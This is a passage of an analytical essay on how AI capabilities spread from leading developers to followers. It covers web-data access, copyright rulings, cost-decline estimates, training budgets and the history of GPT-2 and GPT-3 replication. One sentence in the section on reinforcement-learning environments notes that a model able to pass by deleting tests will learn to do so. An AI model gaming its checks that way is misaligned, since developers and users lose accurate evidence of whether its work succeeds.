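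Researchers have more freedom under a separate exception, which has no opt-out. LAION, a non-profit association in Hamburg, publishes a free list of 5.85 billion links to images with matching descriptions. It had to download the images to check the descriptions, and a photographer sued over one of them. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* summarises the appeal ruling of December 2025, in which the court held that LAION could rely on the research exception. The photographer then appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which will rule on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). That ruling could also affect anyone who assembles public text for research.

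American law has no equivalent opt-out. Developers there rely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission, and judges apply it case by case. Two federal judges in California ruled on AI training in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay the authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered little evidence that its models harmed the market for their books, but he suggested that better-prepared plaintiffs might often win.

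These cases make the source of a copy very important. In the United States, a developer can buy a book, scan it and train on it with some confidence, but a free download from a pirate site could cost far more than the book. In January 2025, Vincent, who writes about data and AI, noted that unsealed documents in the Meta case suggested people in the industry believed their competitors used pirated libraries too. If they were right, part of the quality of some leading models comes from books that no public pipeline could lawfully include.

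### Whether closure favours large developers

Large developers can afford a $1.5 billion settlement, which is more than it costs to build a leading system from scratch and would bankrupt almost any newcomer. Licences with dozens of publishers cost less, but they are also easier for large developers to afford. A company that runs a search engine has another advantage, because sites that block its crawler risk disappearing from its search results. Lee and Becker complain that this favours incumbents and tempts new entrants to disguise their crawlers. Cloudflare has an interest in the complaint because it sells tools for controlling crawlers, but People Inc's experience with Google supports it.

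University groups and small companies depend on Common Crawl, which sites block nearly as often as they block OpenAI. A site's robots.txt file cannot distinguish between commercial and academic users of the archive. A publisher that blocks Common Crawl to keep its articles out of commercial models therefore also withholds them from researchers who use the archive.

In 2024, however, sites restricted OpenAI far more often than its lesser-known rivals, and Longpre and colleagues concluded that this asymmetry tends to help less familiar developers. Longpre told 404 Media, in *The Backlash Against AI Scraping Is Real and Measurable*, that site owners cannot work through hundreds of crawlers to decide which to block, and that some developers ignore robots.txt. Two studies from 2025 found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl did obey it. Such restrictions hinder careful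 developers more than careless ones, which makes them less likely to slow the whole field.

Defenders of premise (1) can also reply that a new line in robots.txt stops future visits but does not remove pages from archives that people have already downloaded. FineWeb still contains the educational pages that Common Crawl can no longer fetch. Even if courts ordered all unlicensed text withdrawn, the openly licensed Common Pile would remain, and it was enough to train a model that matched the first Llama.

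This is a good reply about reproducing existing models, because text from before 2024 was enough to train the models of 2024. It is weaker for a developer trying to keep pace with new ones. An archive becomes outdated as new software, research and events appear, and each year more of the new material is closed to crawlers or available only under contract. The established laboratories also ran their own crawlers before blocking became common, so they may hold old pages that Common Crawl never fetched. Current evidence suggests the disadvantage is modest for general educational text and larger for news.

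### The finite stock of public text

Developers would run out of new text even if the web were completely open. *Will we run out of data?* (2024), by Villalobos and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI, estimated the effective stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate allows for differences in quality and for some repeated use of the same text in training. The paper projected that developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032 if training sets kept growing as they had.

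Doubling Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens three times would give 288 trillion, almost the whole central estimate. Developers may run short of good text well before that, because the estimate includes a lot of text that a strict filter like DataComp-LM's would reject.

The limited supply of public text affects the largest developers first, although people often present it as a problem for followers. There is plenty of text for someone who wants to match a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, but not for the leader, who needs more than anyone has used before. The shortage would then limit the leader's performance and let others catch up, unless the leader found something other than public text to train on.

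Synthetic data is one candidate, but critics worry that models trained on their own output will deteriorate. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that this happens when each generation learns mainly from the output of the last. Rare material disappears first, and eventually the text turns to nonsense. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that models do not collapse if developers keep the original human text and add synthetic text to it. No sensible developer would throw away its human text, so the second experiment is closer to actual practice.

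Synthetic data works best where a computer can check it. A model can attempt a programming problem a hundred times, and the developer can run each program and keep the ones that pass the tests. These may be better than the model's usual work, so training on them can improve the model. No comparable check exists for an essay on the causes of the First World War. Synthetic text can therefore add a lot to the supply of training data in mathematics and code, but less reliably in other subjects.

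A developer with a stronger model can generate training data that its followers cannot, because the model writes better examples and solves harder problems. A follower can take a shortcut by using a stronger model that someone else has trained.

### Data that developers buy or earn

Post-training needs material that hardly exists on the public web. A web page may contain a finished contract, but it rarely records how the lawyer chose the terms or which of two drafts the client preferred. Developers get this material in three main ways.

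Developers pay experts to write training data that a web crawl does not supply. A doctor, engineer or accountant writes a realistic request and a good answer to it, or compares several answers and explains which is best. If each example took two hours to write and check, at $100 an hour, ten thousand examples would cost $2 million. That is much less than the cost of a leading training run, but more than most university groups could spend. Volunteers and companies have published some post-training data for free, including a large pool of questions and answers from Nvidia that the Olmo team used. Free collections are more useful for common tasks than for specialised work, where somebody has to find the expert first.

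They also build or buy reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. An environment for programming might work as follows:

1. The developer takes a real software project with a known fault and puts a copy on an isolated machine.
2. The model reads the files, edits them and runs commands until it considers the fault fixed.
3. A program runs a set of hidden tests and returns a score, for example 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails.
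4. The developer repeats this many times and adjusts the model's parameters so that the actions in high-scoring attempts become more likely.

Collecting the software projects is easier than turning them into useful training tasks. The tasks have to be hard enough to teach the model something but not so hard that it never succeeds, because training has nothing to reinforce when every attempt scores zero. The scoring must also be hard to cheat, since a model that can pass by deleting the tests will learn to delete them. Someone has to repeat this work for spreadsheets, web browsers, scientific software and every other kind of job the developer wants the model to do.

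Leading developers spend heavily on such environments, though reliable totals are scarce. *The Information* reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Actual spending may differ, but the amount discussed is thousands of times what the computing for the FineWeb experiments cost.

Product use is the third source. Millions of people ask a popular assistant for help, rephrase the question when the answer is bad, and accept or reject its edits to their code. A developer whose terms allow it can turn logs of these interactions into training examples and can see which tasks its model fails at. A newcomer without customers cannot download equivalent data. The logs may also contain text from sites that block training crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that a site may block GPTBot but allow the crawler that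 fetches pages for ChatGPT's users, so its content can enter a conversation and, if the company trains on conversations, the next model.

A leading developer that trains a model but keeps it in-house does not get the logs that public use would have generated. Withholding a release for safety therefore somewhat slows the developer's own progress, as well as reducing its revenue.

These barriers are lower for a developer willing to wait. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on technology and China, reports that frontier laboratories pay a premium for the newest datasets and environments, which vendors often sell more widely and much more cheaply some months later. It gives the example of two identical laboratories, one of which waits, pays a tenth of the price for the same training and can spend the difference elsewhere. The tenfold discount is hypothetical, so the real saving could be much smaller. ChinaTalk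 also describes leaks of usage data through a grey market in China for access to Claude, where some resellers sell their customers' prompts and the model's answers as training data.

Premise (2) therefore needs a qualification. Anyone can download web text good enough to pretrain a capable model, but a developer that wants to match a recent assistant or agent also needs data that takes money, customers or time to obtain. Well-funded rivals have the money and the customers. Smaller followers can wait and buy the data later at a lower price, but only while someone else pays full price for new material. Because frontier laboratories will pay a premium, vendors build environments for tasks that models cannot yet do. If the leading buyers stopped buying, vendors would have less to resell a few months later.

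## What training costs and how fast the cost falls

Anyone can download text, but training on it takes chips and electricity. According to premise (3), the compute for a given capability becomes affordable over time. This is plainly true of old capabilities. The price of recent ones is falling too, but published estimates of how fast differ enormously, and researchers disagree about whether new methods help small developers as much as large ones.

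### Why capabilities spread while the largest spenders stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues model performance as *p = a(h(i))*, where *h* gives the compute that *i* dollars buy and *a* gives the performance that this compute produces. Each year, better chips let a dollar buy more compute, and better methods get more performance from the same compute. Suppose that these improvements together have the same effect as multiplying every developer's budget by a factor *k* each year. After *t* years, a developer that spends *i* dollars gets the performance that *i × k^t* dollars would have bought at the start.

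This performance effect and the access effect both follow from *k*. Under the access effect, a capability that first cost *L* dollars costs *L/k^t* dollars after *t* years.

The waiting time until a smaller budget *B* is enough follows from setting *L/k^t* equal to *B*:

*t* = ln(*L/B*) / ln(*k*)

If the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of *k* each year, a capability that first required a $100 million training run will cost $1 million after ln(100)/ln(*k*) years. That is 4.2 years if *k* is 3 and 2.6 years if *k* is 6.

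The formula also gives the lag between two developers that keep spending those amounts. If *k* is 6, the developer with $1 million is 2.6 years behind the developer with $100 million, and will still be 2.6 years behind a decade later. A hobbyist with $1,000 is 6.4 years behind the developer with $100 million. A higher *k* shortens these lags but doesn't change the order of the developers.

In practice, the largest spenders have raised their budgets. If the leader multiplies its spending by *g* each year while the follower's budget stays flat, the lag grows by ln(*g*)/ln(*k*) years every year. If *k* is 6, a leader that doubles its budget annually adds nearly five months to its lead each year. Old capabilities still get cheaper at the same rate, so premise (3) remains true while the follower falls further behind.

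### Performance ceilings and secret methods

The order matters less when performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of handwritten digit recognition, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. Some ceilings are practical, since a voice-controlled device with a fixed list of commands gains nothing from better recognition of rare words.

Even near a performance ceiling, a system that is only slightly better than its competitor may take most of the reward. Pilz and colleagues mention trading, where a slightly faster trader can take the whole profit, and litigation, where one side's argument has to beat the other's.

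Secret methods, unlike ceilings, lengthen a leader's lead. If a leader finds a way to train with half the compute and tells no one, its budget in effect doubles. This adds ln(2)/ln(*k*) years to its lead, or again almost five months if *k* is 6, until the method spreads. Pilz and colleagues add that Google, Meta and Amazon design some of their own chips, so they may also pay less for each operation than an outsider does.

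Secrecy therefore makes *k* differ between developers. A leader benefits from everything the field publishes and from its own unpublished discoveries. Followers get the published work immediately but the leader's unpublished discoveries only later.

### How fast the cost of a fixed capability falls

The most direct way to estimate *k* is to compare what two developers paid in different years to reach the same test score. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which makes *k* about 3.8. In 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of what it cost to train in 2020, which makes *k* roughly 3.2. The 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 over seven years makes *k* about 2.5.

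Those figures are in dollars and include the effect of cheaper hardware. Studies of recent models usually estimate training compute instead, because few developers publish what they paid. Cost falls faster than the compute required, because each operation also gets cheaper, by a factor of perhaps 1.4 a year.

For some time the standard estimate came from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers models from 2012 to 2023. It implies that the pretraining compute for a given performance fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Anson Ho, who led that work, has since produced a higher estimate with other colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, proceeded as follows:

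1. They took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted a single scale, on which each model has a capability and each benchmark a difficulty.
2. They compared larger and smaller versions within three generations of Meta's Llama models, where the training recipe stayed the same. On average, capability rose by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute.
3. They subtracted this contribution of compute from the capability of the leading models. What remained, the contribution of better methods and data, rose by 0.297 a year.
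4. Getting the same gain from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168) times as much of it each year, or about 6 times.

Step 2 is the weak one because its result depends on the slope used, giving 4 with the slope from Llama 2 and 20 with the slope from Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues give a full range of 1 to 50, where 1 would mean no improvement. Their central estimate rose to 9 when they looked at the models with the best methods for their compute instead of the most capable models. They excluded distilled models because a student model's training compute leaves out the compute used to train its teacher.

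In the same month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper uses a simpler method. For each of a dozen score levels on a combined index of ten benchmarks, it plots the successive models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, and measures how fast the compute fell. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's confidence in each level was 57-fold.

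The individual slopes ranged from about 2 to almost 30,000. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind and one of Ho's co-authors, objected that a method with such scattered results is unreliable. He also suspected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, had distorted the answer, because their developers were widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods by using a lot of compute. In the discussion of the post, the author removed both models and found that the weighted average was 44 and the median was still 16. Shah accepted that the two models did not explain the result.

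His other objections are harder to resolve. Developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data. Many recent models also reason at length before they answer, which moves some of the cost from training to use. Even so, Shah agreed that 3 was too low. The author expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, fairly close to the fall of about 13-fold that Shah's forecast implied for one score level.

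| Source | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute | Time for a 100-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining compute, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 4.5 years |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | Training compute, without distilled models | 6 (range 1–50) | 2.6 years |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | The same | 9 (range 3–40) | 2.1 years |
| MIRI, median | Least compute used to reach a given score, 2023–2025 | 16 | 1.7 years |
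| MIRI, weighted average | The same | 57 | 1.1 years |

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these and other estimates, which range from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300 a year. It gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. At 10, the compute needed for a given capability falls 100-fold in two years. The same fall takes 6.6 years at 2 and 1.2 years at 50. The estimates are too uncertain for an argument to depend heavily on a precise value of *k*.

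Estimates can also appear to agree when they measure different things. Several sources gave a factor of 3 or 4 a year, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that some of them refer to training efficiency and another to the cost of running a finished model. The two may change at different rates, since distillation can make a model much cheaper to run.

MIRI's estimate has the widest spread, but it measures what premise (3) is about: how much compute the next developer needs once somebody has reached a capability. It is a poor guide to how quickly the frontier would advance with compute held fixed, as its author says. Followers can catch up faster by drafting behind a leader, so some of the measured fall in compute happens only because a leader went first. A 16-fold annual fall is fairly good evidence that capabilities spread, but it cannot show that followers would manage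 without a leader, because it includes gains that came from the leader's work.

Better data probably explains much of the rest. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, came out almost six years after GPT-2. Epoch AI calculates that a tenfold annual gain would make it about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which is hard to attribute to their designs alone. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han compared the gain from replacing GPT-2's model recipe with a modern one to the gain from replacing 2019 web text with a modern collection, at small scale. On what they call a naive reading, most of the progress between 2019 and 2024 came from the data. If that is right, anyone with a computer can get a large part of the savings by using the free datasets.

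### Whether small budgets catch up

The queue in the simple model never closes, yet Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that small developers will end up close to the frontier. They measure performance by loss, the average error in predicting the next token, which falls with compute *C* roughly as follows:

*L(C)* = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

More compute cannot reduce a model's loss below 1.7. As a model approaches that limit, each further improvement takes far more compute than the last.

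In a hypothetical example, one developer spends $1,000 on every model, while a second starts at $1,000 and raises its spending about 3.6-fold a year. Chips improve 1.4-fold a year and methods 2.8-fold, so the combined yearly improvement, *k*, is about 3.9-fold for both developers. The gap in loss between their models widens for 3.3 years and peaks at about 0.20. After ten years it has shrunk to 0.09, even though the second developer by then spends about $340 million on a model. After twenty years it is about 0.01.

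The lag in time, by contrast, grows. By the formula above, it increases by ln(3.6)/ln(3.9), or about 0.9 years, every year. After a decade, the small developer needs another nine years to match the loss the leader has reached by then. The claim that the difference between the two developers eventually stops mattering therefore depends on whether loss is the right thing to measure.

The evidence in *Meek Models* is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models with a fixed, low price per use had narrowed the gap with the best ones on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, but this compares running costs. For training, they had only parameter count as a rough proxy for compute, and those data were inconclusive, with some sign that the gap was constant or widening. They also concede that reinforcement learning and synthetic data could invalidate the paper's own model, since developers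 would no longer be approaching a fixed target set by human text.

*Meek Models* assumes that better methods help a $1,000 run as much as a $340 million one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that it did not hold. All three people who wrote *Meek Models* also worked on this second paper.

"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" examines an estimate that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Its small-scale experiments removed well-known improvements one at a time and measured how much extra compute the model then needed. Together, these improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. Other improvements from published work, such as better tokenisers and datasets, added less than another factor of 10. The combined saving was therefore less than a factor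 of 100, which left most of the estimated gain unexplained.

They looked for the rest in methods that help more at larger scales. They trained both transformers, the network design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, the older design they replaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the two curves to the compute of a notable model in 2023 gives a factor of 352. At that scale, the Chinchilla rule, a better way to divide compute between a larger model and more text, contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. The three factors multiply to roughly 3,400.

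Over eleven years, that is a gain of about 2.1-fold a year for a developer at the large scale. For a developer that stayed small, the total gain was less than 100-fold, or at most 1.5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that at 10^16 FLOP, better methods may have achieved less over a decade than better chips did. The price of training GPT-2 fell about 2.5-fold a year, including the effect of cheaper hardware, which is well below most recent estimates for larger models. This fits their account, but it is only one example and therefore weak evidence.

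The factor of 352 warrants caution. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the result depends on extrapolating about 100,000 times beyond the data. More careful tuning of the LSTMs could also shrink the difference. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for a change in the slope of these curves among historical models and judged it negligible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large scales but offers another possible explanation, that researchers developed methods suited to large runs because budgets were growing. If so, researchers with small budgets and no prospect of larger ones might have found different improvements.

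Even if the finding is right, it weakens premise (3) less than one might expect. A method that saves more at larger scales makes a capability that needs a lot of compute much cheaper, but the savings shrink as less compute is needed. The cost could therefore fall quickly from a frontier laboratory's budget to a well-funded start-up's, but a constant *k* would be too optimistic about the further fall to a hobbyist's budget.

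A small budget hinders pioneering new methods more than it hinders adopting existing ones. A researcher with little money may test a method, see a modest gain and drop it, even though it would have been a breakthrough on a large run. A University of Chicago team reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and confirm. Followers can adopt such a method cheaply once it is known to work, but only someone with a large budget can show that it does.

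*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a third paper from the same MIT group, proves that the performance gap between a leader and a follower with a smaller budget always closes if the measure of performance has an upper limit. If it has none, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log log *C*, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. If the leader's compute grows as *b^t* and the follower's as *a^t*, their logarithms, *t* log *b* and *t* log *a*, keep a constant ratio, and taking logarithms again turns that ratio into a constant difference. A measure that grows like log log *C* therefore leaves the gap unchanged, and hardly any unlimited measure in use grows that slowly.

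Whether a cheap model can catch up may depend on how the same skill is measured. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use AI agents. One gives the agent tasks that take a few hours and cares how often it succeeds. Because the success rate cannot exceed 100%, a cheap model will eventually serve this engineer almost as well as an expensive one. The other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible, and for that purpose the most expensive model stays ahead indefinitely. Chess resembles the first case, since a cheap phone can now beat the world champion and the greater strength of the best engines makes no difference to the champion.

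This result still holds when some methods favour large scales, because those methods act like faster growth in the leader's budget. It also holds when some methods are secret, provided that the field as a whole keeps improving. Both kinds of method can delay convergence, perhaps for a long time. The result fits the argument examined here when the worry is a fixed threshold, such as a model good enough to guide a novice through making a pathogen. Developers with small budgets will cross that threshold some years after those with large ones.

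### What each budget bought in 2025 and 2026

Few developers publish the full cost of training a model, but several recent projects have disclosed either their costs or how many chips they used and for how long. Karpathy's $73 model comes from nanochat, his small public code base for training a chatbot. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre trained Apertus, a public multilingual model, on a state-funded supercomputer. Prime Intellect and Arcee, two American start-ups, built INTELLECT-3 and Trinity Large.

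| Builder and system | Chips and time | Money | What it bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy, nanochat | 8 H100s for 3 hours | $73 | GPT-2's score on 22 tests |
| Prime Intellect, INTELLECT-3 | 512 H200s for about 2 months | about $1.5 million | Post-training of another company's 106-billion-parameter model |
| Allen Institute, Olmo 3 32B | 1,024 H100s for about 56 days | $2.75 million | A reasoning model trained from scratch, close to Qwen 3 32B |
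| Swiss institutions, Apertus 70B | about 6 million GH200 chip-hours | about $12 million | Pretraining on 15 trillion tokens |
| Arcee, Trinity Large | 2,048 B300s for 33 days | about $20 million for the whole project | A 400-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 17 trillion tokens |
| Frontier laboratory | Tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months | hundreds of millions of dollars | A leading system |

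The costs for INTELLECT-3 and Apertus are calculated at the Allen Institute's rate of $2 per chip-hour, which may be too low for their newer chips. The rows also cover different expenses. Arcee's $20 million includes salaries, data and three smaller models, and the frontier figure includes staff and data. The figures for nanochat, INTELLECT-3, Olmo 3 and Apertus cover only computing, so they leave out expenses such as engineers' pay.

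The price of a final run also excludes the experiments that led to it. DeepSeek put the final training of its V3 model at $5.6 million and said that this left out earlier research and trial runs, but newspapers widely repeated the figure as the cost of the model. For frontier developers, the earlier work is the larger expense. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that only a minority of that went to final runs of models it released. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, in addition to computing.

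This helps followers more than the table suggests. The leader pays for failed experiments as well as successful ones. A follower that learns which methods worked can skip many of the failures, so its total cost may be much closer to the cost of its final run. How much it can learn depends on what the leader publishes or accidentally reveals.

A competent team can train a useful model from scratch for several million dollars, and a start-up with $20 million can train one of a size that only a handful of companies could manage a few years ago. Thousands of organisations could find that much. Far fewer could find hundreds of millions of dollars, and fewer still could do it again for the next model.

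The lag formula gives a rough estimate of how far a smaller budget puts a developer behind. Suppose a leading system costs $500 million and a follower has $20 million, a ratio of 25. The follower would be 1.4 years behind if *k* is 10, Epoch AI's best guess, and 2.9 years behind if *k* is 3. These figures are illustrations based on a guessed budget, and they assume the follower trains everything itself.

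INTELLECT-3 shows how much a developer can save by not pretraining its own model. Prime Intellect started from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had already pretrained, and paid only for the later stages of training. The $1.5 million is a realistic cost for anyone who can download a good base model, but it would not have covered INTELLECT-3 if Z.ai had not released its weights.

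## Know-how, and how GPT-2 and GPT-3 were reproduced

A developer with plenty of text and chips still has to know how to train a model with them. Premise (4) is that this know-how spreads, and its defenders often point out that outsiders reproduced GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's models from 2019 and 2020. Two graduate students released a copy of GPT-2 a little over six months after OpenAI announced it. The first open replication of GPT-3 took almost two years and came from Meta, one of the richest companies in the world.

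### GPT-2 and its staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, but released only the smallest. It also withheld the training text and part of the training code, although its paper explained how it had built the model and the dataset. OpenAI feared that people would use the larger models to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). OpenAI released the larger sizes one at a time, in May, August and November, and looked for signs of misuse in between.

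OpenAI had other motives besides fear of misuse. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis, draws on interviews with 42 people in AI research, including a senior member of OpenAI who described the decision as partly symbolic. Before the stakes became higher, the company wanted to challenge the habit of publishing everything. It also thought Google was close behind. In January 2019, Google researchers published a related design and listed generating realistic long articles among its uses. OpenAI's staff expected Google to release such models in the ordinary way, and wanted to influence the debate before it did.

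Outsiders soon estimated what it would take to copy GPT-2. Howard (2019) published his calculation the day after the announcement, in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's previous model, which had taken a month to train on eight graphics chips, so training GPT-2 in a month should take 80 chips. Renting them would cost about $50,000, and trial and error might double that. Howard expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months. A group willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight chips and a machine to put them in for about $20,000. An assistant professor at New York University told reporters that one person with enough compute could copy the model in a month or two.

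### The copies of GPT-2

Grover, the first serious rival, appeared in late May. It was a similar family of models that specialised in fake news, and researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built it in about two months. They published the training code but at first gave the largest model only to researchers who asked for it.

In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had replicated the largest GPT-2 and would release it unless somebody changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on the project and had never worked with this kind of model before. Google had lent him computing worth about $43,000. He told Shevlane that OpenAI's published code was about 80% of what he needed.

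OpenAI's head of policy called Leahy and described how propagandists might use the model, but Leahy still leaned towards releasing it. A researcher at MIRI then argued that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that the field needed a habit of caution before anyone built something more dangerous. Leahy agreed and did not release the model.

The model also turned out to be much worse than GPT-2, although Leahy had followed the public description closely enough to believe he had succeeded. Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project, thought Leahy had got nearly everything right but had used too little text and probably missed some important training settings.

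Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did better. They first had to rebuild GPT-2's training data. OpenAI had withheld this dataset, called WebText, but had explained that it collected pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least three. Reddit's voters had in effect filtered the web for quality, and anyone could use their votes. Gokaslan and Cohen took the links from a public archive of Reddit posts, downloaded the pages, extracted the text, and removed pages in other languages, near-duplicates and very short documents. Their version, OpenWebText, contained about 8 million documents and 38 gigabytes of text, close to the size of the original.

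In August 2019 the students released OpenGPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On standard tests of text prediction, it was generally a little worse than the largest GPT-2 and better than the second largest. The students had used $500,000 worth of free computing from Google to train ten models, each in a slightly different way, and the first was the best. Gokaslan thought somebody could train one for under $10,000 by taking more than a month and skipping the experiments. But the students needed those experiments to know that their first model was good enough to keep.

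In September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model. Shevlane concludes that a malicious actor would have had to wait about four to seven months to download something similar to the full GPT-2. Howard's guess about the cost was therefore reasonable, and the wait was indeed at least a couple of months.

### Why copying GPT-2 was cheap, and why some held back

Google had a commercial reason to be generous. It sells computing on its own chips, called TPUs, and code for training a large model has to suit the hardware it runs on. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google wanted more published work that people could do only on TPUs. Nvidia responded in August 2019 with Megatron, a model of 8.3 billion parameters, and published the code for training it on Nvidia's chips. Gokaslan said that a high-school student with that code and enough money could train a model like GPT-2. Companies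 that sell chips gain customers when more people can train large models, so they have a lasting reason to spread this part of the know-how.

Several organisations that could have released a rival model chose not to. Nvidia did not release Megatron's weights, which a member of OpenAI attributed to fear of bad publicity. Hugging Face trained its own version of GPT-2 but promised not to release a larger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 followed the same schedule, although it thought OpenAI had exaggerated the risk. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard trained a model of 1.4 billion parameters and did not release it either. The gap of several months therefore reflects these organisations' restraint as well as the difficulty of the work, and a comparable model would probably have appeared sooner without that restraint.

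OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November. Solaiman and colleagues reported little evidence of misuse and thought that staged release mainly affected people with low or moderate skill. They accepted that withholding the full model could not keep it from determined people, because OpenAI had already described the method and released the smaller versions. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that the number of similar models in circulation contributed to the decision to release it.

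OpenAI made its original choice without knowing whether, or how soon, other laboratories would publish similar systems. Nine months after the announcement, it had still largely failed to find out how far other replication attempts had got. Solaiman and colleagues recommended that laboratories set up ways to share this information, since the effect of one publication decision often depends on what others decide.

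Staged release also works only while the developer can keep the later stages secure. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI at first offered only through a hosted service. Somebody leaked its weights 12 days later.

### GPT-3 and the slower race to match it

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the largest GPT-2. OpenAI sold access to the model over the internet and did not release its weights.

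Leahy became a founder of EleutherAI, a volunteer collective. *EleutherAI* (2022), the group's own history, dates its start to July 2020 and gives a public replication of GPT-3 as its first goal. The volunteers built The Pile, one of the early public datasets, without any funding, but they again relied on sponsors for computing. Google's free allowance was too small for a model of this size, so, as VentureBeat reported, they made a deal with CoreWeave, a cloud company. CoreWeave supplied hardware, and the group would use it to train a model and release that model publicly.

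The Decoder reports that EleutherAI released models of 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters in March 2021. In July it released a 6-billion-parameter model that matched a similarly sized version of GPT-3. A 20-billion-parameter model followed in February 2022. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) describes it as the largest publicly available model of its type that its developers knew of. It was less than an eighth the size of the full GPT-3.

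Ben Cottier examined nine models, including GPT-3, and consulted about 30 experts for Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. He found that DeepMind finished training a better model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3's publication. DeepMind didn't announce Gopher until a year later, so anyone who relied on publications would have thought DeepMind was 19 months behind.

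Meta explicitly set out to replicate GPT-3 and succeeded with OPT-175B, published in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. Across 14 tests, OPT was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average, which just met Cottier's threshold for an equally good model. Researchers could apply to download its weights. Cottier's estimates for the two projects are below, with his 90% ranges in brackets.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
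|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including experiments and failed attempts | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run came largely from better chips. Meta used Nvidia's A100, which could be up to six times as efficient as the V100 that OpenAI had used. Cottier says published methods and free software also made the work easier.

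Meta still needed trial and error even though it came second. By the central estimates, about three-quarters of the computing in both projects was used for work other than the final run. The ranges are too wide for a close comparison, but the estimates give little support to the idea that a follower can read the leader's paper and carry out only the run that works.

### What held the followers back

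Cottier ranks access to compute as the main obstacle, followed by expertise in machine learning and engineering. Data was not a serious bottleneck. He estimates that collecting the raw text for GPT-3 would cost about $660,000, and that total compute cost about 31 times as much, with a 90% range of 7 to 97. New algorithms were not a serious bottleneck either, because developers had published most of the necessary ideas.

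This is a problem for an argument that starts from the free availability of web text. In the best-studied case, text was one of the cheapest inputs, and getting it for free would have cut a developer's costs by only a few per cent.

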